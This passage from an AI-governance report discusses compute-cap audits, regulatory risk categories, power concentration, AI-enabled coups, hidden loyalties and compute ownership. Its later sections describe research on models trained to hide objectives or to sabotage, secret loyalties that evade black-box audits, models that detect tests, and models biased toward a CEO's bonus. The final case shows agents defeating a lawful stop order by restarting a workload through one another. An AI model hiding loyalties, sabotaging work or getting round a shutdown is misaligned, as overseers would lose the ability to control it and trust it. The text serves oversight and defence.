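Dean and Larsen think the basic version of their audit isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even then. They give this headline figure without saying what it is 6 per cent of, and the answer makes a large difference to a 15 per cent cap:

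| | If the error is 6% of all computing | If the error is 6% of the reported capabilities computing |
|---|---|---|
| Highest true share when a company reports 15% | 21% | 15.9% |
| Excess in a fleet of 100,000 equal chips | 6,000 chips | 900 chips |
| Reduction from 66% | 3.1-fold | 4.2-fold |
| Share a company could report and be sure of staying under 15% | 9% | About 14.2% |

If the error is a share of all computing, a company could spend 21 per cent of its computing on capabilities work, 40 per cent more than the cap allows, without the auditor finding anything wrong. That would still be a big cut from 66 per cent. The danger is that a company that suspects its competitors are all at 21 per cent has a reason to go there too. If the error is a share of the capabilities figure, it hardly matters. A regulator that didn't know which was right would do better to plan for the larger error,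 and could do so by setting the reported limit at 9 per cent.

Even the larger error assumes that the extra measures work. Nobody has yet tested this kind of audit on a company that was trying to defeat it, so the 6 per cent figure comes from reasoning about the design rather than from measurement.

### Research that serves both safety and capability

Auditors can count GPU-hours precisely and still disagree about what they were used for. For example, training models on human feedback grew partly out of safety research, but it also helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use. A company doing this work today could reasonably classify the compute as either safety research or product development.

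Dean and Larsen would count a job as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. They admit this is hard to define precisely, but they think the exact definition matters little as long as companies can't use the non-capabilities category for work that greatly advances capabilities.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) look for a definition under which restricting capabilities work would slow AI progress substantially, even if companies relabel or adjust their projects to get around the restriction. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on how to classify a given project. They point out that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet these requirements. They prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies spend the rest of their computing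 on safety and give outsiders access to models, which spreads power and information about what the models can do.

Westover and Sheffield accept that some work will be misclassified, and would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than the reverse. Some useful safety research would therefore compete with product development for space under the cap, and a company might drop the safety research first because it earns less. Westover and Sheffield also suggest that narrow safety research and narrow product development could lose their exemptions if experts found the definition too hard to apply. Removing the exemptions would put more safety research in competition with product development.

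They also treat projects that use little computing as negligible. This keeps the auditors' work manageable but fits poorly with Barnett's finding. If a small experiment can lead to an important new training method, the amount of computing in a category is a poor guide to how much its projects advance AI. One reply is that a company usually has to test such a discovery at a larger scale before relying on it, and auditors would see that test.

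The August 2026 proposal by Lifland and colleagues avoided the classification problem by requiring companies to publish the work they did with their safety compute. The newer disclosures leave classification to auditors again, but companies could keep more of their research private, which they might insist on for work involving dangerous capabilities or security.

### Criticism and alternatives

Leicht (2026, *Putting Pacing Into Practice*) thinks limits on inputs such as computing are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but finds them "fairly easy to game". He would combine them with safety standards that developers must meet before going further and limits on how fast they may progress. A cap restricts a company least when the company already planned to do what it requires. Leicht notes that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has suggested moving more of the company's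 computing from R&D to customers, which a cynic could attribute to Meta being better at selling products than at making breakthroughs.

Dean and Larsen list seven ways to attack their own scheme. They worry most about misclassified work and research run on computing outside the company's accounts, and they warn that both can happen without deliberate deception. For example, a capped developer's staff might use a rival's public model to help with their experiments. The rival would log this as service to a customer, and it would never appear in the capped developer's records. Transcripts could expose some of this use, but the log would omit them for customers whose provider has promised not to keep their data.

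Another option is to limit which models may do AI research. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, would rather block companies from using new models internally than reallocate their computing. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, the AI Futures Project's elifland and romeo (2026) reply that caps on AI R&D compute are about as good or slightly better, though they might change their minds. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a delay on new models has more lasting benefits. A delay would still need the disclosures, since auditors would have to check that no restricted model was running on undeclared chips.

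A limit on results could avoid some of the arguments about which research counts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Developers would promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In December 2026 Anthropic published its own loss figures in response. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) supports work on shared measures but says that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so a company could presumably make a model much better at AI research without changing its loss. Loss does reflect more efficient training methods, though, which a count of operations misses.

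IFP, an American think tank, suggests setting thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research, and encouraging companies to shift resources to safety or to wider use of AI only once they pass a threshold. This avoids slowing down too early. But a company would have to measure the danger in time, and it would be judging its own work just when it had the most to lose by stopping.

Researchers also disagree about which activities should give up computing. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its computing between capabilities research, safety research and customers. Dean and Larsen would take computing from research and give most of it to customers, while Gan asks whether computing for extra safety research should come from customers. In his main scenario, moving computing from customers to safety research early on reduces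 the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial danger is lower. Cutting capabilities research as well improves the result by less than one percentage point.

This objection to a cap is weaker than it looks, because the model limits how far the regulator may delay any new capability and so excludes a long slowdown. The probabilities also depend on assumptions about how well safety research works. Gan's results are still relevant to the classification problem. In the model, committing a fixed share to safety before anyone knows how productive the research will be has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capabilities.

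The reallocated computing would also still exist. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research organisation Forethought, criticises a related AI Futures Project plan under which the United States and China would pause software progress while building up large amounts of computing. If the deal broke down, that computing would make the acceleration much faster. A domestic cap has a milder version of this problem. In the illustration, a company that abandoned the cap could raise its capabilities computing from 20 to 66 per cent of its total overnight, more than tripling it, if it was willing to turn customers away.

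### Who benefits, and which decisions AI takes over

A company that follows the illustration would give its customers about two and a half times as much computing as before. Westover and Sheffield welcome wider access because it spreads power, but the disclosure wouldn't show how widely access had spread. The 51 per cent could go to millions of students and small businesses or to a few banks and ministries. The internal log would record each customer's account and the model that served it, which could also help expose gaps between internal and public models (discussed in the chapter on power concentration). It wouldn't record who gained from the answers or who lost work because of them.

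Kulveit and colleagues see much of the danger in the computing that serves customers. Racing slows if companies move computing from research to customers, but AI then becomes cheaper and more plentiful, which makes it easier for those customers to replace their staff. The city that uses AI to allocate social housing would appear in the log as an account and a token count. Its entry might look the same in the first year, when officials read every application, as in the fifth, when nobody does. An auditor with permission to read the transcripts could see the applications and the system's recommendations, but not whether an official had thought about a case before approving it.

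## What auditors are asked to examine

An auditor who can read a company's records, test its models and interview its staff could learn more about structural risks than a sensor or a count of chip-hours would reveal. But auditors check what a standard requires, and current standards mostly cover weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape human control. These standards touch on epistemic erosion and mention power concentration, but leave out most of what drives structural risk.

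### How an audit works

An audit needs a standard, access to the system or company, evidence, and a report. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) shows how the auditing company Eticas gets from a named risk to a grade. Its example is a chatbot that reveals personal information, which seven existing frameworks list as a risk.

The test puts somebody's email address into a conversation and measures how often the model later reveals it. In published results for an early version of GPT-4, the rate was 0 per cent when the tester simply asked, 51 per cent after the tester showed the model one example of such a disclosure, and 84 per cent after three. Eticas converts each rate into a severity from 0 to 5, here 1, 4 and 5, and bases the grade on the worst result, which gave an E, the lowest grade. Averaging the three rates to 45 per cent would have hidden how sharply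 disclosures rose after just one example.

The grade also depends on where Eticas sets its thresholds. A disclosure rate of 60 per cent or more gets the highest severity. If the model instead repeats personal data from its training, 30 per cent is enough, because the user never entered the data and doesn't know it is at risk. Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe these thresholds as a first attempt. Anyone grading a structural risk would have to set similar thresholds with much less to base them on.

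For this test, the auditor only had to ask the model questions. Other checks need more access:

| Access | What the auditor sees | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | The model's answers | How the model behaves when prompted |
| Model internals | Its reasoning, the numbers it computes along the way, versions without safeguards | Whether the model is hiding an ability or behaving differently under test |
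| Company records | Training decisions, computing use, internal reports, staff interviews | Whether the company does what it says |

Companies worry about leaks, so deeper access usually comes with conditions. An early text of the Illinois General Assembly's audit law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives auditors all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. But the company may require auditors to read the documents on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. It may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the audit's result.

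Under the same text, the auditor must report whether the company substantially complied, explain any material deviations and describe the evidence. The company then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

### Which risks the rules name

California's SB 53 requires large developers to manage "catastrophic risk". Under the definition in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law's text, this is a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

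- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The words "single incident" exclude most structural harm. If a chatbot contributed to one death in each of 60 unrelated incidents, the deaths would total more than 50, but the definition wouldn't apply. A city that gradually stopped making its own housing decisions might never have an incident. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which matters for power concentration because a government could lawfully use AI to replace officials who might otherwise refuse its orders.

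Illinois uses California's definition, and so does New York's RAISE Act, according to MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) instead gives New York's threshold as 100 people, but either threshold excludes the same structural risks.

The European Union's rules are broader. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the AI Act. Every signatory has to assess four risks: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, for example through deception or personalised targeting.

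This covers part of epistemic erosion. It would apply to a model that someone could use to mislead millions of voters, but probably not to the case of the philosophy student who lost confidence in her own reasoning, because nobody set out to influence her.

The Code defines "loss of control" as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This differs from gradual disempowerment, although the term sounds similar. The city in the housing example could shut its system down at any time, but nobody left in the office would know how to do the work.

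Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks. An appendix gives examples to consider, including risks to democratic processes, freedom of expression, public mental health and economic security, and risks from concentration of power. If a signatory decides that its model poses one of these risks, it has to analyse the risk and judge whether it is acceptable.

However, the Code treats a risk as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A company could argue that power concentration comes from markets and politics instead. It would be making this judgement about its own power, but would have to describe its reasoning to the EU's AI Office.

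Companies' own frameworks are closer to the state laws. As described earlier, Google's and OpenAI's frameworks focus on misuse and misalignment, and also track AI that could speed up AI research. Another developer's framework lists the Code's four risks as its primary categories, according to a copy published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2025).

In the table, a dash means that the document doesn't name the risk:

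| | Misuse | Accident or loss of control | Racing | Power concentration | Epistemic erosion | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Weapons, cyberattacks | Loss of control of a model | Self-improving AI only | An example to consider | Harmful manipulation | – |
| California SB 53 | Weapons, autonomous attacks | Escape from control | – | – | – | – |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | – | – | – | – |
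| Illinois law | As in California | As in California | – | – | – | – |
| Google's and OpenAI's frameworks | Weapons, cyberattacks | Misalignment | Automated AI research only | – | At most, deliberate manipulation | – |

So the claim that these tools mostly help oversee misuse and accidents is largely right about what auditors have to examine today. The EU Code is the main exception, and it leaves much of the decision to the companies.

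### Where the law requires an outside audit

Most developers don't yet have to hire an outside auditor. California's SB 53 requires them to describe how they use outside assessors but not to commission an audit. The state's expert group had recommended outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York's original law required a yearly audit, but lawmakers removed that requirement before the law took effect, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). They also removed a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

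Illinois became the first state to require outside audits when its governor signed the law in July 2026. From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must have an independent auditor check each year whether they comply with the law. Levi and colleagues put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For every company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. This corresponds to a small *F* in the earlier example of two developers that skip testing, so even a very good auditor might not change their behaviour unless customers or investors also reacted to the report.

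In September 2026 California passed two laws that regulate auditors. One sets criteria for independent verification organisations. The other creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from doing the audits the law covers. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) explains that those audits assess the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so their scope depends on what other laws require. Most state AI laws are about bias, discrimination or consumer deception, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. California's auditors may therefore examine more than catastrophic risk, but they won't examine racing unless lawmakers write a rule about it.

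The EU Code requires a company to have outside experts test its model unless the model is similar to one that already counts as safe, or the company searches early for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The Code requires an outside check of the company's risk management only "as appropriate", so outsiders will examine models more often than companies' decisions about them.

Federal efforts focus on testing models for particular dangers. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) welcomes a recent executive order's call for a classified benchmark for cyberattack capabilities. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, has proposed an industry-funded body that would test models companies volunteered up to 30 days before release. Taylor objects that this would give the companies too much control over the measurement. He helped establish the federal government's AI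 testing centre and wants it to publish tests as well, starting with biological weapons, child safety and ways to trace synthetic material. Tracing synthetic material could help with epistemic erosion.

### Audits against a company's own promises

Under the Illinois law, each company writes much of the standard it is audited against. The company publishes a framework that describes its danger thresholds and safeguards, and the auditor checks whether the company followed it. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the audits confirm compliance with companies' own standards.

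AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right place to start because AI changes faster than lawmakers can write detailed rules. Companies also know their own models better than legislatures do.

But racing can weaken the standard itself. Suppose a developer's framework promises eight weeks of testing before each release. When a rival starts releasing models after five, the developer changes its framework to five weeks and keeps to it. The next audit finds full compliance. Illinois requires the developer to publish material changes with a justification within 30 days, so outsiders could see that the promise had become weaker, but nothing in the law would stop the developer from cutting the five weeks to three.

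### Proposals to audit whole companies

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its models, computing hardware, security and decision-making. They argue that testing one component can lead to false conclusions about the company's overall risk, and that a model can cause harm even if the company only uses it internally.

A test of the car's vision system alone could have missed the cause of the Uber crash. An auditor who also read engineering records and interviewed staff might have learned about the disabled brake in time for the company to fix it, but would have had no power over the competitive pressure behind the decision to disable it.

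Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine intentional misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security and "emergent social phenomena". The last category comes closest to structural risk. Their examples are addiction to AI and chatbots that facilitate self-harm. These mostly affect a company's own users, so an auditor could investigate them by studying one product. The category might also include changes in how a whole society reasons, but to investigate those an auditor would need evidence from far outside the company.

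One auditing proposal defines four levels of assurance. The first corresponds to the best current practice and is the recommended starting point for all advanced AI. The second, the near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more private information and relies less on the company's own statements. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible.

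Today most outside assessors work from public information and public products. When companies grant deeper access, they can substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. Brundage and colleagues want rules that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and a body that audits the auditors. They also want continuous monitoring, because a change to the model can make a finding misleading within days or weeks. A yearly audit like the one in Illinois could be out of date for most of the year.

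These reforms would make audits more reliable. They wouldn't by themselves add racing or gradual disempowerment to the list of things auditors look for.

### Why audits favour misuse and accidents

The explanation is partly political, since lawmakers agree more easily about bioweapons than about how much power a company should have. Audits also work best when there is a responsible party, a threshold and a system with clear boundaries.

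Suppose five developers each promise "testing in line with industry practice", and each tests new models for ten weeks. One cuts this to nine and the others follow. After several rounds of cuts, all five test for four weeks. A different auditor visits each company and correctly reports that it kept its promise, because four weeks is now industry practice.

No single developer is responsible for the drop from ten weeks to four, because each one responded to the others. Nobody set a minimum, so four weeks isn't a breach. An auditor who sees only one company can't tell that all five moved together. In the email test, by contrast, one company built the model, the auditor could run the whole experiment on it, and Eticas had decided that 60 per cent was far too high.

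Financial incentives may also steer audits away from structural risks. Companies buy audits to reassure customers, investors and insurers, who mainly want to know about losses they might have to bear. An insurer can price the risk that a model leaks customer data, but it has little reason to pay for an estimate of how much influence citizens will have over their government in 2040.

### Could the same access answer structural questions?

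None of this means that auditors couldn't examine structural risks. Brundage and colleagues already want them to see how companies divide their computing power, which is also what auditors of compute disclosures would check. With that kind of access, auditors could answer questions like these:

| Risk | A question for one developer's auditor | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | Has the company cut its testing after rivals' releases? | A minimum that applies to all rivals |
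| Power concentration | Who can use models the company hasn't released? | A rule about who should have access |
| Epistemic erosion | Do users check the chatbot's sources less often than they used to? | Evidence of how well people reason without it |
| Gradual disempowerment | Which customers let the model act without a person's approval? | Records of what happens in the customers' offices |

Auditors could also test a model for hidden loyalties, which the chapter on power concentration covers.

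For racing, auditors mostly lack a rule to check against. If a law required six weeks of testing, the five auditors in the example would each have found a breach. Even before such a law existed, a regulator could notice the trend by comparing their reports. The EU's AI Office is well placed to do this because every signatory to the Code has to send it a report on each model, including how the company tested it and plans to develop it over the next six months. The Code's drafters expected only 5 to 15 companies to have these duties, so the comparison would be manageable. But in a statement published with the European Commission's text, they warned that nobody at the office was responsible for following developments at the frontier, and recommended a special unit for it.

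Auditing wider effects on society also has a precedent in the EU's Digital Services Act, whose audits Cooley (2026) compares with Illinois's. The Act requires the largest online platforms to assess their effects on elections and public debate, and to undergo yearly independent audits of whether they meet their obligations. An auditor can therefore check whether a company has seriously examined its effects on society, even if nobody can say exactly how much harm is too much. But a company could follow the procedure carefully without changing its behavior.

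Gradual disempowerment is harder for auditors to examine because the EU Code covers model developers but not the systems that customers build with the models. Auditors would need the authority to visit customers, such as a housing office, as well as developers.

Auditors would also need a different standard. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies six requirements from political theory to existing ways of governing AI. One is non-domination, which requires that the people affected by a decision can effectively challenge it and have it overridden. An auditor could investigate this in the housing office by checking who heard appeals and counting how many applicants appealed and how often the office changed its decision.

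Rost made all the ratings himself and offers the results as hypotheses, so they are far from a finished audit standard. He also warns that more access won't always help auditors, because recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour. Test detection is less of a problem for an auditor who studies what happens to appeals, since the evidence comes from people's actions as well as the model's.

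One of his cases involves a rule that directly limits delegation. COMPAS is a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult it, but required written warnings about its limitations and said that its score must not determine the sentence. An auditor could easily check whether the warnings were in the files. It would be much harder to show that a judge had let the score determine the sentence, because a judge who agrees with the score after careful thought may impose the same sentence as one who simply follows it. The auditor would have to compare many cases, ideally including some where the judge decided before seeing the score.

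## Power concentration

A small group could use AI to seize power, or it could build up market and political strength until nobody could challenge it. Auditors are more likely to catch a seizure of power, because the people planning it have to break or change existing rules. A company, by contrast, might come to own most of the world's AI chips without breaking any law.

### AI-enabled coups

*AI-enabled coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (April 2025), considers AI much more capable than the systems of that time and describes three developments that would help a few people overthrow a government. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only those leaders. Someone could build AI systems that seem to serve the public but secretly work for one person. A few people could keep the strongest AI for themselves and use it to plan, develop weapons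 or hack into an army's robots.

There is a technical tool for each danger, and a way to defeat each tool:

| Danger | Main tool | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| AI workforce loyal to a leader | Published rules for how models behave | The leader changes the rules |
| Hidden loyalty | Audits of models, training data and code | The loyalty doesn't show during the audit, or someone falsifies the records |
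| Exclusive access | Logs of who uses internal models and for what | Only the leader's allies read the logs |

Governments are still far from replacing their staff with AI, but 64 per cent of US federal employees already use it daily or several times a week (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026, *AI Integrity*). Davidson and colleagues want developers to publish rules that require models to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass security or plant hidden loyalties in AI systems. They also want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no single person controls enough of it to stage a coup.

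Such rules are hard to write because many steps towards a coup are legal. A president's staff might ask a model to draft an emergency law, list the officials whose contracts end this year, and write a speech attacking the judges, and none of these requests looks like a coup. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest logging requests and reviewing the pattern over many sessions, along with each person's role and duties. Such reviews help only if a plotter needs a lot of assistance. In an army, a single obeyed order might be enough, so Davidson and colleagues would keep AI systems out of the military until the systems are far more robust.

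A model may also favour its boss without anybody asking it to. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested AI models that were told they reported to a chief executive whose bonus depended on raising current earnings. The models became significantly more likely to recommend cutting investment, which raises earnings now but harms the company later. The effect disappeared when the bonus depended on something the decision didn't affect. The models often worked out how their advice would help reach the bonus target, and didn't treat this as a conflict of interest. Changing the models' instructions reduced the bias, but a general disclosure of the conflict didn't eliminate it.

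The experiment suggests that a rule against obeying improper orders isn't enough, because these models gave bad investment advice without receiving an improper order. Such advice is very different from a coup, but an auditor could repeat the test, replacing the chief executive with a minister and the bonus with an election.

Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards. They expect a few to be harder to remove, such as legislative oversight, or terms of service that a supplier enforces through its own software. They also argue that leaders have a reason to agree to safeguards early, before any of them knows who would otherwise end up in charge.

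### Hidden loyalties and the blind audits

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a model as secretly loyal if it advances a particular actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users knowing. The paper mentions a leading model in public use that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that a model can give one person's views unusual weight, though it doesn't prove that anyone planted a loyalty.

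Davidson and colleagues worry most about leaders of AI companies. A chief executive who had replaced the research staff with obedient AI systems could tell them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the executive, and no other human would need to know. Those models would make later generations loyal too, perhaps eventually including the ones controlling robots that the company sold to an army.

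In 2025 Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden objective. It trained the model to exploit errors in a reward model (a program that scores answers during training) and to conceal this. The errors included favouring answers that recommend films. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how four human teams then investigated the model. Teams with access to its training data found the objective, but a team that could only question the model didn't.

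Later tests mostly used AI systems as auditors. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI auditor won the same game 13 per cent of the time, or 42 per cent when many copies worked in parallel and combined their findings. Winning depended on searching the training data and looking inside the model. Anthropic had used this game while developing the auditor, so the figures may be too favourable.

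In January 2026 Anthropic tried a different auditing game with five models, three of which it had trained to sabotage the company's work. A human researcher, helped by an AI auditor, correctly identified which models were saboteurs within two hours (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). The AI auditor alone caught only one saboteur, because averaging its scores over thousands of conversations hid the clear evidence it had found against the other two. These saboteurs were easier to catch than a secretly loyal model would be, since nobody had trained them to hide their sabotage.

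*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test with 56 models and 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalty to a country. An AI auditor could make ten guesses about each model. It succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time by chatting with the models and 58 per cent with the best additional tool. That tool helped much less with models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger concealment training.

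*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports the closest test of a hidden loyalty so far. Auditors who questioned the models detected nothing until they knew who was supposed to benefit, and little even then. Checks of the training data worked better.

These results apply only partly to a real hidden loyalty. The model in the 2025 game showed its habits in ordinary answers about recipes or phone plans, so they could always be observed. A hidden loyalty may show only when the beneficiary's interests are at stake. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* places loyalties on a scale from a narrow trigger to constant judgement about when to act. A model that constantly judges when to act could choose not to act on its loyalty during an audit.

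Auditors may also not be able to rely on the training data, the evidence that helped them most in the experiments, where it was genuine. A chief executive who planted a loyalty might also control the training records, and could choose the auditors. The January test shows that Anthropic can catch a model that works against Anthropic, which is a different problem from catching one that works for the head of the company.

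Davidson and colleagues therefore want outside auditors to have access to the data, the code and its change history. They would split a model's development among several teams so that no team could insert a loyalty alone. A company could also detect later tampering by taking a digital fingerprint of each finished model and keeping copies in several safe places. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs and records of where training data came from, but they consider all the main defences significantly underdeveloped and doubt the market will pay for them. In June 2026 they thought models weren't yet capable of the most sophisticated loyalties, though they expected this could change soon.

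Repeated audits might help if a loyalty has to pass through several generations. If auditors check five generations in a row and each audit has an independent 13 per cent chance of finding the loyalty, all five would miss it about half the time (0.87^5 ≈ 0.50). With a 42 per cent chance per audit, all five would miss it about 7 per cent of the time. The real miss rates would probably be higher, because an audit is likely to miss a loyalty that an earlier audit of the same kind missed. Auditors would therefore do better to change their methods between generations.

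A hidden loyalty may still be easier to look for than other hidden aims. Only a few people or states could plausibly be the beneficiary, so auditors could test for each of them, and one company's models could check another's. Lamerton and Roger's results give limited support to this idea, since knowing the beneficiary helped their auditors a little. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that catastrophic harm would require three conditions to hold at once, including that the beneficiary can train the AI to be loyal. But the same post warns that a state that subverted a widely used American model could gain substantial geopolitical leverage while the United States remained largely unaware.

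### Exclusive access to the strongest models

A leader who kept the strongest AI for personal use wouldn't need to plant a loyalty in it. The models could follow orders perfectly, and the danger would come from the person giving them. A log of who uses which internal model, for what purpose and with how much computing power would be useful in this case. The compute logs described earlier contain much of this information.

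If a chief executive began using a tenth of the company's chips for a secret project, an independent reader of the log would notice. The log meets the first two conditions of the test of reach, because there is something to observe and a person to attribute it to. The company would still need a rule against secret projects and a board or regulator that could stop one. Davidson and colleagues would send the information to employees, officials, expert bodies and legislators from all major parties, so that one recipient loyal to the chief executive couldn't suppress it. Security would also have to stop even the most senior executives from using models without safeguards or switching off the log.

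In November 2026, there were signs that the gap between internal and public models had grown large. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report for Axios that employees at the two companies fear some unreleased models may be too dangerous ever to release. The sources described internal systems far more capable than anything either company had released, according to Faisal's (2026) summary, *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models*. Staff were debating whether to keep future models internal, sell narrower products to a limited group, or stop training stronger models.

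Keeping a dangerous model internal is a sensible precaution against misuse by customers, but it also gives the company's leaders exclusive access to the model, even if nobody is seeking power.

Disclosure would show how large the gap is between a company's internal and public models, but wouldn't close it. Suppose a company reports that its internal model completes 80 per cent of a set of difficult tasks and its public model 50 per cent. Three months later it reports 90 and 60 per cent, so the gap is still 30 percentage points. To close it, the company would have to release the stronger model, share it with selected outsiders or stop using it. Each option has drawbacks, and a disclosure rule doesn't specify which to take. Publishing the figures might widen the gap if rivals trained stronger internal models to catch up.

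Davidson and colleagues would give the public as many capabilities as possible and share the more dangerous ones with auditors, oversight bodies and several branches of government. This would weaken the leaders' monopoly without giving everyone help designing weapons. To slow racing, Lifland and colleagues proposed a rule that companies may use only older models for AI research. The rule would also narrow the gap between the leaders and everyone else, by limiting what the leaders themselves can use.

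### Who owns the computing power

Power can also become concentrated without anyone plotting to seize it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google alone had about a quarter, equivalent to around 5 million H100 chips.

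OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the best-known models, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Together with xAI, they probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, compared with about 16 million in operation worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The worldwide total depends on how long buyers take to install new chips.

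Three of the most prominent developers had less than a quarter of the world's AI computing power, so a monopoly by any one of them looks less close than it does from the ownership figures alone. But this also means that OpenAI and Anthropic depend on the companies that rent them computing power, some of which, including Google, compete with them. A provider could legally weaken a rival by raising its prices or by giving its own researchers the newest chips.

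Compute accounting is good at measuring this kind of concentration because chips are countable and investigators can trace most of them to an owner. But there is no general standard for deciding whether 71 per cent is too much or five owners are too few. Competition law mostly punishes companies for how they gain or abuse a dominant position, not for being large. An accurate register of chips could help a competition authority judge a merger or spot a company that rents out chips favouring its own business, but only if lawmakers had given the authority legal grounds to act.

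### How the tools could concentrate power

A system for monitoring powerful actors can also give power to whoever controls it. Sastry and colleagues warn that compute governance could threaten personal privacy, leak commercial and strategic secrets, and centralise power. For example, suppose a government requires cloud companies to record who runs each workload and on what data. The government might detect an illegal training run from these records, but it would also see that a newspaper was using AI to search leaked ministry documents, or that an opposition party was analysing voters in a marginal district.

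Compliance costs can favour large companies. If a full audit cost $2 million, it would take 0.01 per cent of annual revenue from a company that earns $20 billion and 20 per cent from one that earns $10 million. California and Illinois limit this effect by reserving their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. For a company just above that threshold, the same audit would cost 0.4 per cent of revenue. This is probably too little to drive anyone out of the market, but the combined cost of several such duties might lead a small developer to sell itself to a large one.

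Whoever sets technical standards also gains influence. In 2019 Google announced a redesign of the interface that extensions use in its Chrome browser. The new interface didn't ban ad blockers but limited how they could work, as Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) describe in *Agentic AI*. Google, which also sells a great deal of advertising, gave security and speed as its reasons. Gamba and colleagues see a similar pattern in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI agents to other software. Platform providers make up the board that has authority over the protocol, and groups representing users or the public have no formal standing. Gamba and colleagues think these choices are still open to challenge because the standard is young.

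Control could also slip away from a government that has a perfectly good off switch. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, analyse an imaginary military data centre that five AI agents help to run. The government has lawfully ordered a dangerous workload to stop. There are two ways in which the agents could restart it while each followed its own rules:

- The scheduling agent classifies the workload as critical and makes a standby copy, which the stop order doesn't cover. The agent responsible for continuity of service then starts the copy.
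- The planning agent designates the workload as critical, and the cyber-defence agent flags the official who gave the order as unauthorised. This cancels the order, so the continuity agent restarts the workload.

Five agents can form 31 different groups. Eight contain both the scheduling and continuity agents, and two more contain the planning, cyber-defence and continuity agents without the scheduler. So 10 of the 31 groups can defeat the order, but no single agent can do it from normal conditions. An auditor who checked the agents one at a time under those conditions would find nothing wrong with the off switch.

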